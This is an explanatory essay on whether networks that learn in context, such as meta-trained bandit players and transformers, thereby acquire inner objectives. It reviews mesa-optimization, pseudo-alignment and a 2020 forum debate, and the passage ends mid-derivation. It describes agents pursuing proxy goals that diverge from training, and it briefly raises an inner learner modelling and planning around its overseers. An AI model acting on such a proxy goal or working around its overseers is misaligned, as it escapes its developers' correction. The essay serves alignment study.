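# Does a Learned Learning Algorithm Entail a Learned Objective?

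## Learning algorithms, objectives and the claim that one brings the other

A learned learning algorithm is a procedure that a neural network acquires in training and that lets it improve at a task as it receives more data or experience, while its weights stay frozen. A language model, for instance, does better on a problem when its prompt includes a few worked examples of the same kind. Smaller networks can do the same with slot machines and curve fitting. Since 2019, researchers in AI safety have argued over whether a network that learns in this way must also have acquired an objective, meaning a criterion of its own that could diverge from the one its developers trained it on. If so, every language model that learns from its prompt already has such an objective, and researchers should find out what it is. If not, the ability to learn is poor evidence about what a system will pursue, and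 other evidence is needed.

### How a network with frozen weights can learn

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Developers pick a training objective, which is either a loss (a measure of error, to minimize) or a reward (a measure of success, to maximize). For each weight, gradient descent computes which direction of change would improve the score on a batch of examples, then moves the weight a small step that way. After many steps, the developers stop training and freeze the weights. In supervised learning, developers score the network's output against a known right answer. In reinforcement learning, there is no known right answer. The network acts in an environment and sometimes receives rewards, and training strengthens whatever tended to come before high reward. The network's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed.

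Freezing the weights fixes the formula and leaves the inputs free to vary, which is all that learning needs. Consider a program that keeps a running average. When the t-th number arrives, it applies one line:

new mean = old mean + (new number − old mean) / t

The line never changes, but the estimate improves with every number because the program stores the mean between steps. A recurrent network similarly stores a list of numbers, called the hidden state, as it takes in its input one step at a time. At each step, its frozen weights combine the old state with the new input to produce the new state. A transformer, the design behind current language models, instead uses its whole context, meaning the text or record of events in its input so far, at every step.

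The bandit problem is the standard small test of learning by trial and error. A player has a limited number of pulls on several slot-machine arms, each with a fixed but unknown chance of paying out. To play well, the player must try the arms, keep track of the results, and move to the best one without giving up on the others too soon. Suppose developers train a recurrent network on thousands of bandit problems with different odds, giving it its last choice and the resulting reward at every step. Because the best arm varies between problems, the network needs a policy that depends on past choices and rewards to do well across all of them, and gradient descent can find one. With its weights now frozen, the network starts a new bandit problem by trying different arms and ends by pulling mostly the best one. Meta-learning is training on many related tasks so that a network learns new ones quickly.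 In-context learning is improvement that comes from material in a network's input or memory, with no change to its weights.

Researchers disagree about what happens inside a transformer while it learns in context. Minegishi (2025) mentions two explanations. One treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which the network in effect estimates which task it is probably facing. The other holds that the network carries out something like gradient descent on the examples in its context. In the research agenda *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) pose two open questions side by side: whether in-context learning is sophisticated pattern-matching, and whether it is due to "mesa-optimization", the term on which the dispute about objectives mostly depends.

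### The definitions of 2019

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimization". The paper first distinguishes what a system has been optimized to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights, and a route planner qualifies too. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well but is not an optimizer, because a human designer did the searching and nothing in the cap compares options. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, not on how well it performs. On this view, most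 image classifiers are also products of optimization but not optimizers themselves.

Training can, however, produce a network that does search. Hubinger and his co-authors then distinguish two optimizers. The base optimizer is usually gradient descent, and the mesa-optimizer is the trained network. (*Mesa* is meant as the Greek opposite of *meta*, "below" rather than "above".) The base objective, or training objective, is the criterion by which training selects the weights. The mesa-objective, or inner objective, is the criterion the network uses to select among its own possible outputs. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion gradient descent happened to find that gave good performance in training. Hubinger and his co-authors also warn against picturing the mesa-optimizer as a small agent inside the network, because the term refers to the network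 itself, described by the algorithm it runs.

Hubinger and colleagues use a maze to illustrate how the two objectives can differ. An agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn identical scores in every training maze, so training does not favour one over the other. If the agent is then placed in mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors, it may still find the doors, it may fail altogether, or it may keep its skill at navigating but use it to reach the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call the last outcome pseudo-alignment, in which an inner objective agrees with the training objective on past data but disagrees with it elsewhere. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger placed this problem within a broader distinction between outer alignment, which is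 matching the loss function to what humans want, and inner alignment, which is matching the model's objective to the loss function.

The agent that runs to red objects appears to be pursuing them. This apparent goal is its behavioural objective, which Hubinger and colleagues define as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that a given behaviour would maximize. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective. A bottle cap's is trivial, giving 1 for doing what the cap does and 0 for anything else. The red-seeking agent's is more informative, but an observer still cannot tell from it whether the agent plans routes to red objects or has only learned a habit of turning towards red.

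Why would training produce a network that does its own searching, when it could tune good habits directly? Hubinger and colleagues answer with a toy model. Measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of possible policies. Training has P bits to spend across N kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. If the network is to do x bits of optimization for itself on whatever task it meets, training must first spend f(x) bits building that ability. Each task then receives

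(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total, since direct tuning has to stretch over all N tasks while the network's own search goes entirely into the task at hand. Some invented figures make the effect plain. Let P be 1,000, and let each bit of the network's own search cost 10 bits of training. With 5 tasks, pure tuning yields 200 bits per task and pure search 100, so tuning wins. With 100 tasks tuning yields 10 bits and search still yields 100. Meta-learning, which trains on large families of tasks on purpose, is just the setting in which the model favours search.

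The result assumes that f hardly depends on N, meaning that building an optimizer takes about the same effort however varied its problems are. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this is roughly, though not exactly, true. The assumption may be less accurate than they allow, because search methods that work in practice get much of their power from built-in knowledge of their problems, and a wider range of problems requires more of that knowledge.

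### Meta-learning and the closest thing to a mesa-optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish mesa-optimization from meta-learning, or meta-optimization, by the task the system is trained on. In meta-optimization, the task is itself optimization, as when developers train a system to tune gradient descent. Mesa-optimization can happen on any task, if the network ends up optimizing because doing so helps it perform that task.

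Some meta-learning research tries to use mesa-optimization, and Hubinger and colleagues name two examples, both from reinforcement learning. Wang and co-authors argued that their network must be running its own learning procedure, because it handled extremely varied environments without being retrained for each one. Duan and co-authors trained a network by reinforcement learning and described the network itself as doing reinforcement learning. To Hubinger and colleagues, such work seemed closer to producing mesa-optimizers than anything else in machine learning at the time.

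Hubinger and colleagues did not say that the work of Wang and co-authors had produced a learned optimizer. Researchers could see little of what went on inside neural networks, and nobody had a general and precise definition of "optimizer" to test a network against. Wang and co-authors also inferred the mechanism from the behaviour, which the bottle cap example is meant to caution against, since a cap keeps water in a bottle without running any optimization. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say that they ultimately worry about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to expect a coherent objective, but grant that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

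### The argument from learning to objectives

The *August 2019 Newsletter* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had supported the work of Hubinger and his co-authors, drew the connection more tightly. It stated that Ortega and co-authors had independently discussed mesa-optimization in *Meta-Learning of Sequential Strategies*, under the heading of "spontaneous meta-learning". Spontaneous meta-learning means that a network picks up a learning algorithm although nobody set it a meta-learning task. The proof that Ortega and co-authors give shows how a single data source can be equivalent to many, and does not address search inside the trained network. Equating their result with mesa-optimization therefore requires a further premise, that a learning algorithm is a type of search or optimization algorithm. Given that premise, a network that has learned to learn without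 anyone intending it is also an unintended optimizer.

Written out in full, the argument is short:

1. A learning algorithm improves by some measure.
2. To improve by a measure is to optimize for it.
3. What a system optimizes for is its objective.
4. So a network with a learned learning algorithm has a learned objective.

There is a good case for the claim that a learned learning algorithm brings a learned objective with it. Textbook learning algorithms usually come with a loss that they reduce, and it is hard to describe learning without saying what improves. If gradient descent found the algorithm, no programmer chose the measure of improvement either, so the ambiguity of the red doors could affect that measure as it could affect anything else that training selects.

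The running average shows where the argument fails. The mean of a set of numbers is the value with the smallest sum of squared distances from them, and the one-line update is exactly a step of gradient descent on half the squared difference between the new number and the old mean, with a step size of 1/t. The program therefore improves by the measure of squared error, and in a loose sense it optimizes for it. But it never calculates a squared error, never tries out two values of the mean to keep the better one, and represents no objective. Under the 2019 definition it is no more an optimizer than the bottle cap, yet it learns from data. The claim "to improve by a measure is to optimize for it" is true if optimizing means only getting better, but false if it means searching by a represented criterion, which is the meaning used in the argument that mesa-optimizers are dangerous.

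A participant in *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, made a similar complaint about bandits. Any decent policy for a bandit depends on the history of pulls and rewards. The commenter calls this a "very normal fact" about policies, and thinks it has come to look remarkable because researchers had already published methods for bandits and called them learning algorithms. Another complaint in the discussion is that talk of the "likelihood" of mesa-optimization is hard to understand. This complaint has some merit, because if quick adaptation is enough to make a network a mesa-optimizer, then any generally capable network is one by definition, and calling it one gives us no new predictions. The adaptation is still real, and it may still go badly in unfamiliar conditions, but the label is not evidence about what objective the network has,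 or whether it has one.

### Behavioural objective, inner loss and goal

The argument is persuasive partly because the word "objective" changes meaning between its first line and its last. At the start, the measure by which a network improves may be only a curve on a researcher's chart. That is enough to give the network a behavioural objective, but the requirement is so weak that even bricks meet it.

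Even if a network does contain a criterion, it may only be a criterion of fit. A transformer that is given twenty pairs of numbers and the first number of another pair might predict the missing number by fitting a line to the twenty pairs, adjusting the slope to reduce the error. The error is then an inner loss, a measure of how well an internal model matches the data in context. It is an inner objective under the 2019 definition if the network represents it and uses it to guide a search. But only a better line can reduce the error, so the criterion does not rank states of the world or give a reason to act.

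A goal is an inner objective about outcomes in the world, used to choose actions. The agent in the maze has one if it really does search for routes that end at something red. Fears about mesa-optimization are mostly about goals. Hubinger and colleagues single out optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world, and a network that fits lines to pairs of numbers is far from being one. But their 2019 definition covers any criterion a network uses to select among its outputs, whether or not that criterion is a goal. On AXRP, Hubinger described the same thing as "the actual objective that your model might end up pursuing". A network that picks a line by least squares could meet the definition, but it would be odd to say that it pursues anything.

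A bandit player may contain both an inner loss and a goal. For example, it might estimate each arm's payout by reducing its prediction error, then pull the arm with the highest estimate. If it is changed to pull the arm with the lowest estimate, it will seek low payouts instead of high ones, but the rule for updating its estimates can stay exactly the same. Someone who knew only that rule could not tell which payouts the player was seeking.

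The claim that a learned learning algorithm entails a learned objective is much stronger for networks that act than for networks that only predict. Learning to act includes deciding when to try an unfamiliar arm, and trying one is worthwhile only because of the payouts it might lead to, so a procedure for learning to act seems to have a preference about outcomes built in. This still falls short of an entailment, because training may have produced a direct mapping from histories to choices, which explores at the right moments because exploring was rewarded in training and never consults an estimate of a payout. A network can also be broadly skilled, and able to use its skills on new tasks, without dividing into a set of abilities and a single objective that directs them. Human beings do not obviously divide that way. If networks turn out to be similar, that is hardly reassuring, because there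 would be no objective to identify and check.

### Learned algorithm, learned objective, or both

Soon after the 2019 definitions appeared, readers asked whether mesa-optimization requires training to produce the search, or only the objective. In some systems the two have different sources. TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent that Hubinger and colleagues discuss, looks ahead through a tree of predicted states before it acts. Its designers built in the look-ahead, and training supplied the predictions and values it uses. The strongest chess and Go programs at the time likewise combined a hand-written tree search with learned heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues call TreeQN an optimizer by design, and they suggest that building in search might make mesa-optimization less likely, since the network would provide an objective and the programmers would provide the optimization. Their term thus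 refers to optimization that arises inside the learned network.

A learned objective can be just as wrong when it is fed into a hand-written search, and the search will still optimize for it. But the programmers know where the objective enters, so they can inspect it, train it directly towards what they want or restrict its form. When the search is learned too, the objective, if there is one, may be anywhere among the weights.

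The opposite arrangement does more damage to the entailment claim. Andrychowicz and co-authors, whose work Hubinger and colleagues cite, trained a recurrent network to produce the weight updates for other networks, in place of a hand-designed version of gradient descent. Training found the update rule. The loss that the updates were meant to reduce came from the programmers, who could state it exactly. Here is a learned learning algorithm whose objective, at least on the face of it, nobody had to learn. A learning algorithm and an objective can come apart, then, and what remains in doubt is how often they do when training is left to find both at once. That has to be settled network by network, by asking:

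1. What did training produce? It might be a policy that happens to depend on history, a recognizable learning procedure, or a search over options, and only a search fits the 2019 definition of an optimizer.
2. Where does the feedback come from? A network may receive rewards from its environment or correct answers in its context, or it may compute a signal of its own. A signal that the network computes for itself can be wrong in ways that the environment does not correct.
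3. What criterion does the learning serve? It may exist only in an observer's description, or the network may use it; and if the network uses it, it may concern fit to data or outcomes in the world.
4. Could someone change that criterion separately? If one can replace the criterion and leave the rest of the process as it is, which is to say that the process is retargetable, there is good reason to regard the criterion as a distinct part of the network.
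5. What happens outside the training conditions? As long as every door is red, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things behave alike, and it takes a blue door to separate them.

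## Recurrent networks trained on bandit problems

In 2016 two groups used reinforcement learning to train recurrent networks on families of small decision problems, and found that the networks could still learn new problems after their weights were frozen. Hubinger and colleagues judged these systems the closest to mesa-optimizers. The problems are so simple that one can work out the ideal strategy by hand, which makes it easier to see how little one can infer about a network's internal workings from its behaviour.

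### The experiments of 2016

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, wanted a reinforcement learner that needs less practice. Game-playing programs at the time took the equivalent of nearly 40 days of continuous play to master an Atari game, compared with 2 hours for a human player. The researchers used a standard, slow learning algorithm to search for a faster one. At each step, their network receives the current state, its own last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The network keeps its hidden state across episodes of the same problem, and the researchers reset it when a new problem begins. Training maximizes the total reward over all the episodes on a problem, so early exploration can be worthwhile if it leads to more reward later.

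For the bandit problems, Duan and colleagues drew each arm's chance of giving a reward at random between 0 and 1. They compared the network with bandit methods designed by people. The Gittins index scores each arm by its expected reward and by what trying it could reveal, and is optimal under certain conditions. UCB adds a bonus for arms with few pulls so far. Thompson sampling draws a plausible reward rate for each arm given the results so far, then pulls the arm with the highest draw. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the network received an average total reward of 83.5, against 82.8 for an approximate Gittins index, 82.4 for UCB, 76.7 for Thompson sampling and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it received 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. When they trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins player's choices, it performed as well as the Gittins player. Better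 weights therefore existed that reinforcement learning had not found, so a learned algorithm may fall short of what the training objective calls for.

The learned procedure also suited the length of the game. On random decision problems with 10 states and 5 actions, the network beat the best hand-designed method when it had 10 episodes (156.2 against 150.2) and lost to it when it had 100 (1,913.7 against 1,973.9). Duan and colleagues think the network stops exploring sooner than the hand-designed methods, which is sensible when ten episodes are too few to determine the problem's 140 unknown quantities. In small visual mazes, the network took an average of 52.4 steps to reach a target on its first successful visit and 39.1 on its second. Occasionally it failed to retain the target's location and explored the maze again.

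Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, got similar results from a network of only 48 recurrent units. It received its last action, its last reward and the number of the current pull. They trained it on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, set the learning rate to zero, and tested it on 300 new ones. It lost less reward to bad choices than Thompson sampling or UCB did, though more than the Gittins index. (These are averages over the best 5 of 100 training configurations, so they show what such training can produce and not what it usually produces.)

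During training, such a network receives the reward as an input, and the training algorithm also uses the reward to adjust the weights. Once the weights are frozen, the reward is only an input. When Wang and colleagues removed that input, performance dropped to chance on every bandit task. The learned procedure therefore depends on feedback from the environment.

### What correlated arms build in

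Wang and colleagues then made the two arms' reward probabilities dependent. If the first arm gives a reward with probability p, the second does so with probability 1 − p, so pulling either arm gives information about both. On these problems, networks trained on correlated arms did about as well as the Gittins index and better than networks trained on independent arms. On problems with independent arms, they did worse than the networks trained on independent arms.

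An ideal player of the correlated game needs only one running count. It adds 1 for a win on the first arm or a loss on the second, subtracts 1 for a loss on the first or a win on the second, and pulls the first arm whenever the count is above zero. No player can do better if both arms are equally likely to be the better one at the start, because pulling either arm is equally informative. This rule learns and plays optimally without comparing plans or representing payoffs.

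The count would also explain why some networks trained only on arms with reward probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, in either order, did well when p could be anything from 0 to 1. The ideal rule for those two cases is also ideal for every other value of p. Networks trained only on 0.4 and 0.6 transferred poorly, which Wang and colleagues suggest may be because that training was difficult.

Suppose a network that has learned this count meets arms with win probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. Thirty pulls of the first arm will typically bring 18 wins and 12 losses, a count of +6. The count rule assumes that the two probabilities sum to 1, which would put the second arm at 0.4, so the network keeps pulling the first. It averages 0.3 fewer wins per pull than it could, or about 30 fewer over a game of 100 pulls. When the early pulls favour the second arm, the network stays there and the false assumption does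 no harm. If the network breaks ties at random, the count rule settles permanently on the worse arm about one time in six.

The network fails in the bad games because of its implicit prior, meaning the assumptions about which tasks are likely that it behaves as if it held before seeing any data. It may still be pursuing reward, though someone who watched one of these games might conclude that it prefers the first arm. Forcing it to pull the second arm ten times could distinguish these explanations. Nine wins and one loss would take the count from +6 to −2, and the network would switch to the second arm, whereas a network that preferred the first arm would return to it.

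### Exploring without looking ahead

Another of the 2016 experiments looks like better evidence that the network acts for the sake of later payouts. One of ten ordinary arms pays 5 and the rest pay 1. An eleventh arm pays between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount identifies the arm that pays 5. Each game lasts five pulls. On the first pull, the eleventh arm pays 0.55 on average, less than the 1.4 expected from an ordinary arm picked at random. But a player who starts with the eleventh arm and then pulls the arm that pays 5 four times collects 20.55 on average, while one who tries the ordinary arms one by one until finding it collects 11. The trained network started with the eleventh arm, unlike Thompson sampling, which pulls only arms that might be the best.

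However, the informative arm was in the same position in every game, so the network could have learned to start there as a fixed opening move. Training reinforced that move because the later gain exceeded the reward lost at first, and the network need not compare the two itself during a game.

Such agents are usually thought to explore because training rewards them for their total over several episodes, which makes early information valuable. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this explanation, but *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) casts some doubt on it. It describes agents that explored three-armed bandits and earned more than Thompson sampling. The agents still explored, with little loss of reward, when training gave no credit for later episodes. If this result holds, exploration does not show that training rewarded foresight,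 let alone that the network has it.

### The two-step task and the prefrontal cortex

Wang and colleagues also tried a task that neuroscientists use to tell planning from habit. The player chooses between two actions, each of which leads to its own second stage with probability 0.75 and to the other action's second stage with probability 0.25. One stage gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and which stage is better varies from episode to episode. Suppose the player picks the second action, lands in the stage that the first action usually leads to, and gets a reward. A model-free learner, which strengthens whatever came before a reward, will repeat the second action. A model-based learner, which uses knowledge of where actions lead, will switch to the first. The network was trained with a model-free algorithm, but it switched as a model-based learner would.

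Neuroscientists often take this pattern as a sign of look-ahead. Wang and colleagues were more cautious, and suspected that their network was model-free with a good representation of the situation. Only the stage that gives reward changes from one episode to the next. A network that tracks which stage that is can map it directly to an action and will switch at the right moments without looking ahead.

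Two years later Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) proposed that the brain works in a similar way. On the standard account, dopamine signals reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, and this signal slowly adjusts the connections between neurons. They argued that this slow process trains the prefrontal cortex until its activity forms a second, faster learning algorithm. In their view, this second algorithm needs only a recurrent network that receives its recent actions and rewards, reinforcement learning that adjusts the network's weights, and a series of related tasks. Some later biological findings fit the theory. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), Hattori and co-authors found that learning across sessions relied on changes to synapses in one prefrontal region, while learning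 within a session relied on that region's recurrent activity.

The simulations behind the theory show that the learned procedure can differ greatly from the one that trained it. On a bandit whose reward probabilities were sometimes stable and sometimes volatile, the frozen network behaved as if it raised its learning rate in the volatile periods, and about 37 percent of its units tracked the volatility. Its choices implied learning rates orders of magnitude above the 0.00005 used to train its weights. On the two-step task, a more detailed analysis ruled out one model-free explanation of the switching, and the network's prediction errors closely followed those of a model-based algorithm. This evidence is stronger than that from 2016, but a network that merely tracked which stage was yielding reward would also make predictions that reflect the task's structure.

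One simulation bears on whether anyone could change the criterion separately. Wang and colleagues gave the network the prediction error as an input in place of the reward, froze the weights, and altered that input. When they raised it after a lever gave no reward, the network came to prefer that lever. Lowering it after a lever gave a reward weakened the network's preference for that lever. Animals had behaved the same way when experimenters stimulated or blocked their dopamine. Changing this input can thus redirect the frozen network's learning. But the researchers didn't replace any part of the network, so the result does not show that it contains a criterion as a distinct part.

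### The dispute of 2020

In 2020 Adam Scholl described this work on LessWrong, drawing on the 2018 paper and on an interview with Matt Botvinick, who directed neuroscience research at DeepMind. Botvinick had described a second learning algorithm that emerged without anyone designing it. Scholl considered this a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization, and tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce it. This alarmed him, but he also noted that if the theory of the prefrontal cortex is right, every human brain contains one learner trained by another, yet people do not regularly suffer catastrophic conflicts between the two.

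Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of safety research, objected that none of this should change anyone's mind. He called it a "very normal fact" that a bandit policy depends on past pulls and rewards. The same holds under partial observability, when an agent cannot see everything that matters. Reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so it will find one that explores and then settles on an arm. Shah compared this to an agent that plays Pong and looks at the ball to decide where to move. Because the experiments only measured behaviour, he thought they provided about zero evidence that the weights encode a search.

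The first half of Shah's argument is hard to fault. Duan and colleagues had described their own set-up as a problem of partial observability, and *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) likewise treats hidden states and unknown tasks as two reasons to integrate information over time. Scholl replied that the researchers knew machine learning well and had still seemed surprised by the result. He also found it hard to imagine how a network could navigate new mazes so reliably without doing something that deserves to be called search. Shah granted that the researchers' surprise counted against his claim that the result was obvious. He did not object to the phrase "learning algorithm", but he argued that a network that searches and a network that has stored good responses can behave identically in the training environment.

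Hubinger sided with Shah. He thought the result was neither new nor evidence about internal structure. Scholl found this hard to reconcile with Hubinger's own 2019 paper, but that paper had described these systems only as the closest candidates.

Hubinger argued that such networks have to adapt by themselves because training can adjust the weights only after the network has acted. If acting well requires learning, the network must do that learning. Another participant replied that a training algorithm can update the weights after every step, and that the same kind of network would probably emerge anyway. This participant considered gradient descent a clumsy way to keep a tally, because it moves the weights only by small local steps, while a hidden state can change to the new tally at once.

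Nevan Wichers proposed a much simpler mechanism for the picture task that Wang and colleagues had adapted from experiments with monkeys. The network could pick the image with the best record over the last ten steps 90% of the time, and pick at random otherwise. This rule does not involve considering possible actions and scoring them, and the reward is just another input.

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, replied that such a rule is suboptimal and would need very few of the network's units. He said researchers in the field think these networks track sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the past that keep everything relevant to the next choice. For two independent arms, these are the win and loss counts for each arm, and a network that tracks them can approximate ideal Bayesian play.

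The evidence favours Gwern over Wichers on how much the networks track. Networks have learned faster when the odds became volatile and have started with the arm that gives the lowest reward, and a fixed window of ten steps would do neither. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* gives some reason for caution even on this point.

That 2025 paper compares the hidden states of RL² networks with ideal beliefs on two-armed bandits, and attributes the legibility of the beliefs to an added module that learns to predict. More importantly, Gwern's reply does not address Shah's objection. The single count that solves the correlated game is both a sufficient statistic (given the number of pulls) and a simple heuristic, and a player who uses it does not search.

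### Search, control and a run of rainy days

Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, took up the question in his own post the same year. He distinguished two things that people call optimization. One is search, as in the 2019 definition of an optimizer, and the other is control. A controller, such as a thermostat, gets only one attempt and steers the world as it goes, without comparing possible futures. Wichers's rule and the running count are both controllers.

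Demski doubted that a controller that learns is as safe as a thermostat, which cannot plan around the people who might switch it off. An inner reinforcement learner could adapt to new situations and arrive at clever behaviour that training never produced, whether or not it searches. If it was also model-based, as the two-step results suggested, its model might come to include its overseers. One commenter added that most reinforcement-learning algorithms are little more than a thermostat on top of a model, so the comparison is not very reassuring. Demski guessed that training might produce an inner learner because the outer one is too slow, or because rewards are so sparse that it helps for the inner learner to generate its own.

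A network with frozen weights can improve at a task without containing a separate learner. Demski illustrated this with weather prediction. Suppose that most days are sunny and that rain always lasts exactly two days. A system that predicts the weather will pick this up in training, and nobody would say that it learns anything afterwards. Now suppose that rain lasts for varying periods, so that a rainy day makes another more likely. After a single wet day the frozen system predicts rain better, which looks like learning from one example. If the chance of rain also grows with the length of the wet spell, the system gets better at predicting rain with every further example. Finally, suppose that all these regularities drift, so that wet and dry days alternate for a while and then give way to some other pattern. A system that copes with this resembles a general learning algorithm, but each step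 required only a better model of the weather. Demski thought that at some level of variety, a general method of adapting becomes easier to acquire than a long list of cases, and that only then might it count as mesa-optimization.

A related worry is that a system may use the examples only to identify which already-learned task to perform. Demski calls this "task location". A language model given a few worked sums probably uses them to identify the task as arithmetic, rather than to learn arithmetic. Demski wanted to reserve "mesa-learner" for systems with a general learning procedure, and said he had no idea whether the bandit networks qualified.

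In the simplest bandit problems, there may be no real distinction between locating a task and learning one. A network trained on arms that pay out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 only has to tell two tasks apart, which is clearly location. If the probabilities can take any value, the network seems to estimate an unknown quantity, which is closer to learning. Yet it can do either by keeping the same count of outcomes. The picture task is a little more demanding. The network sees two images that did not appear in training, and choosing one of them always brings a reward. After one trial, the best networks chose correctly from then on. They cannot have stored anything about those particular images during training, but they only had to find out which of the two was rewarded.

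Demski at first called the bandit results significant evidence that mesa-optimization is common in existing systems, but after the discussion he called them only a small amount of evidence. He still expected inner alignment problems to be frequent, because he saw no reason for larger systems to stop partway along the range from good models to general learners. That is a reasonable worry about adaptation, but it leaves open what such learners would aim at, since a mesa-learner that only improves its forecasts need not be a mesa-optimizer with a goal.

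### What later work found inside

Scholl had inferred search from skill in mazes. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, tested an inference of this kind by examining a network's internals. They trained a three-layer transformer by showing it the correct actions, whereas the bandit networks were trained with rewards. After training, the transformer's task is similar to that of the bandit networks. With its weights frozen, it receives a record of exploration in an unfamiliar maze, including any rewards, and has to act well from a given position.

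In 5-by-5 grids, the network performed nearly at its best after encountering the reward once. When it had been shown only a roundabout route, it took a shortcut in over 60 percent of tests, compared with 2 percent expected from random choice, and often went through squares that were missing from the record. It appears to do this by working out where it is on the grid, computing the angle to the reward, and moving in that direction. This behaviour looks like planning, but a planner has to consult the steps between its position and the target, and the network hardly used them. When Fang and Rajan blocked its access to the records of those steps at the time of choice, it still chose correctly. It also didn't seem to follow estimates of future reward, as a model-free learner would.

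In branching mazes, the same kind of network learned a different strategy. Going down a branch is correct at only 6 of the 127 positions, all on the path from the root to the reward. While the network reads the record, it marks the steps on this path. When it has to act, it checks whether its current position is marked, follows the path if so, and otherwise heads back towards the root. Fang and Rajan contrast their findings with the model-based reading of the 2016 results, but acknowledge that other tasks may produce more conventional planning.

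The grid network is a capable controller in Demski's sense. It is closer to having a goal than the bandit count is, because it represents where the reward lies and uses this to choose its moves. To show that the goal is retargetable, someone would have to overwrite that location inside the network and see whether the network heads for the new one. Its method depends on the geometry of the grid, so if a wall blocked the direct line, the network would probably get stuck even though its target was still correct.

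Other researchers have asked when training should produce a recognizable learning algorithm in the first place. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied transformers that predict how much reward will follow from a given state under a fixed policy. A standard method for this is temporal-difference learning, which repeatedly applies the update

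w ← w + Σ (r + γ w·φ(s′) − w·φ(s)) φ(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers that describes state s, and w·φ(s) is the current estimate of its value. The reward is r, the next state is s′, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The bracket is the difference between the estimate for a state and the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The update shrinks this difference. The numbers in w exist only implicitly in the transformer's activations and are distinct from its weights. Each layer carries out one round of the update.

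The three proved that weights which carry out this procedure are a global minimum of a natural training loss as the number of layers grows without limit. In their experiments, 30-layer networks learned such weights after training on 20,000 random tasks. They did so even when trained by a different method, which compares predictions with the full sum of later rewards, so the networks had not simply copied their training algorithm. The proof assumes a simplified form of attention and an input that lists every state with its expected successors. It does not rule out other minima or show that training must reach this one. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) extends the result to standard softmax attention with unlimited depth and context, and *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for models that reason in steps.

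These are learned learning algorithms in the full sense, and they have an explicit criterion, an inner loss that measures how well the estimates fit the rewards and one another. This loss works equally well for evaluating good and bad policies. A network that only evaluates policies has no goal, even if its calculations rely heavily on reward. It could have a goal if it also used its estimates to choose better actions, which *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) studies.

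## Networks trained into Bayes-optimal learners

A network trained only on correlated arms plays as if all arms were correlated, although nobody wrote that assumption into it. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), Ortega, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, including several of the bandit researchers, argued that a network trained on a large family of tasks comes to predict and act like a Bayesian statistician who starts from the mix of tasks in training. That starting point is the network's implicit prior, and it is where such assumptions come from. The network need not store it as a list of tasks and probabilities.

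### Where the prior comes from

Most people would continue the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 with 5, but 29 also fits, because the formula t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 29 for t = 1 to 5. The first four numbers fit both rules equally well, so the preference for 5 must come from an expectation that counting is more common than fourth-degree polynomials. Ortega and colleagues use this example to argue that a meta-trained network gets such expectations from the statistics of its training tasks.

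Suppose developers train a network to predict coin flips. Half of the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and half from a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, and the network is never told which coin produced a sequence. Of 2,000 sequences, about 1,000 begin with heads, 900 from the first coin and 100 from the second. The next flip is also heads in about 810 of the 900 and 10 of the 100. The best prediction after one head is therefore a 0.82 probability of heads, the frequency with which heads followed an initial head in training. Bayes' rule gives the same figure, since one head makes the first coin 90% likely and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The network doesn't need to apply the rule, because the frequencies in its training data already match it.

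The general argument is just as short. Let θ stand for a task and P(θ) for its share of training. Let x be a whole sequence of observations and π(x) the probability that the network gives it. The log loss on x is −log π(x), which is large when the network considered x improbable. The average over all tasks and sequences is

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x|θ) [−log π(x)] = −Σ_x P(x) log π(x), where P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x|θ)

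The task drops out on the right because the loss depends only on the sequence. What remains is the entropy of P, which the network cannot affect, plus a measure of the mismatch between P and π that is zero only when the two are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when π(x) = P(x). It follows that the network's prediction at each step must be

π(next | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) P(next | θ, past)

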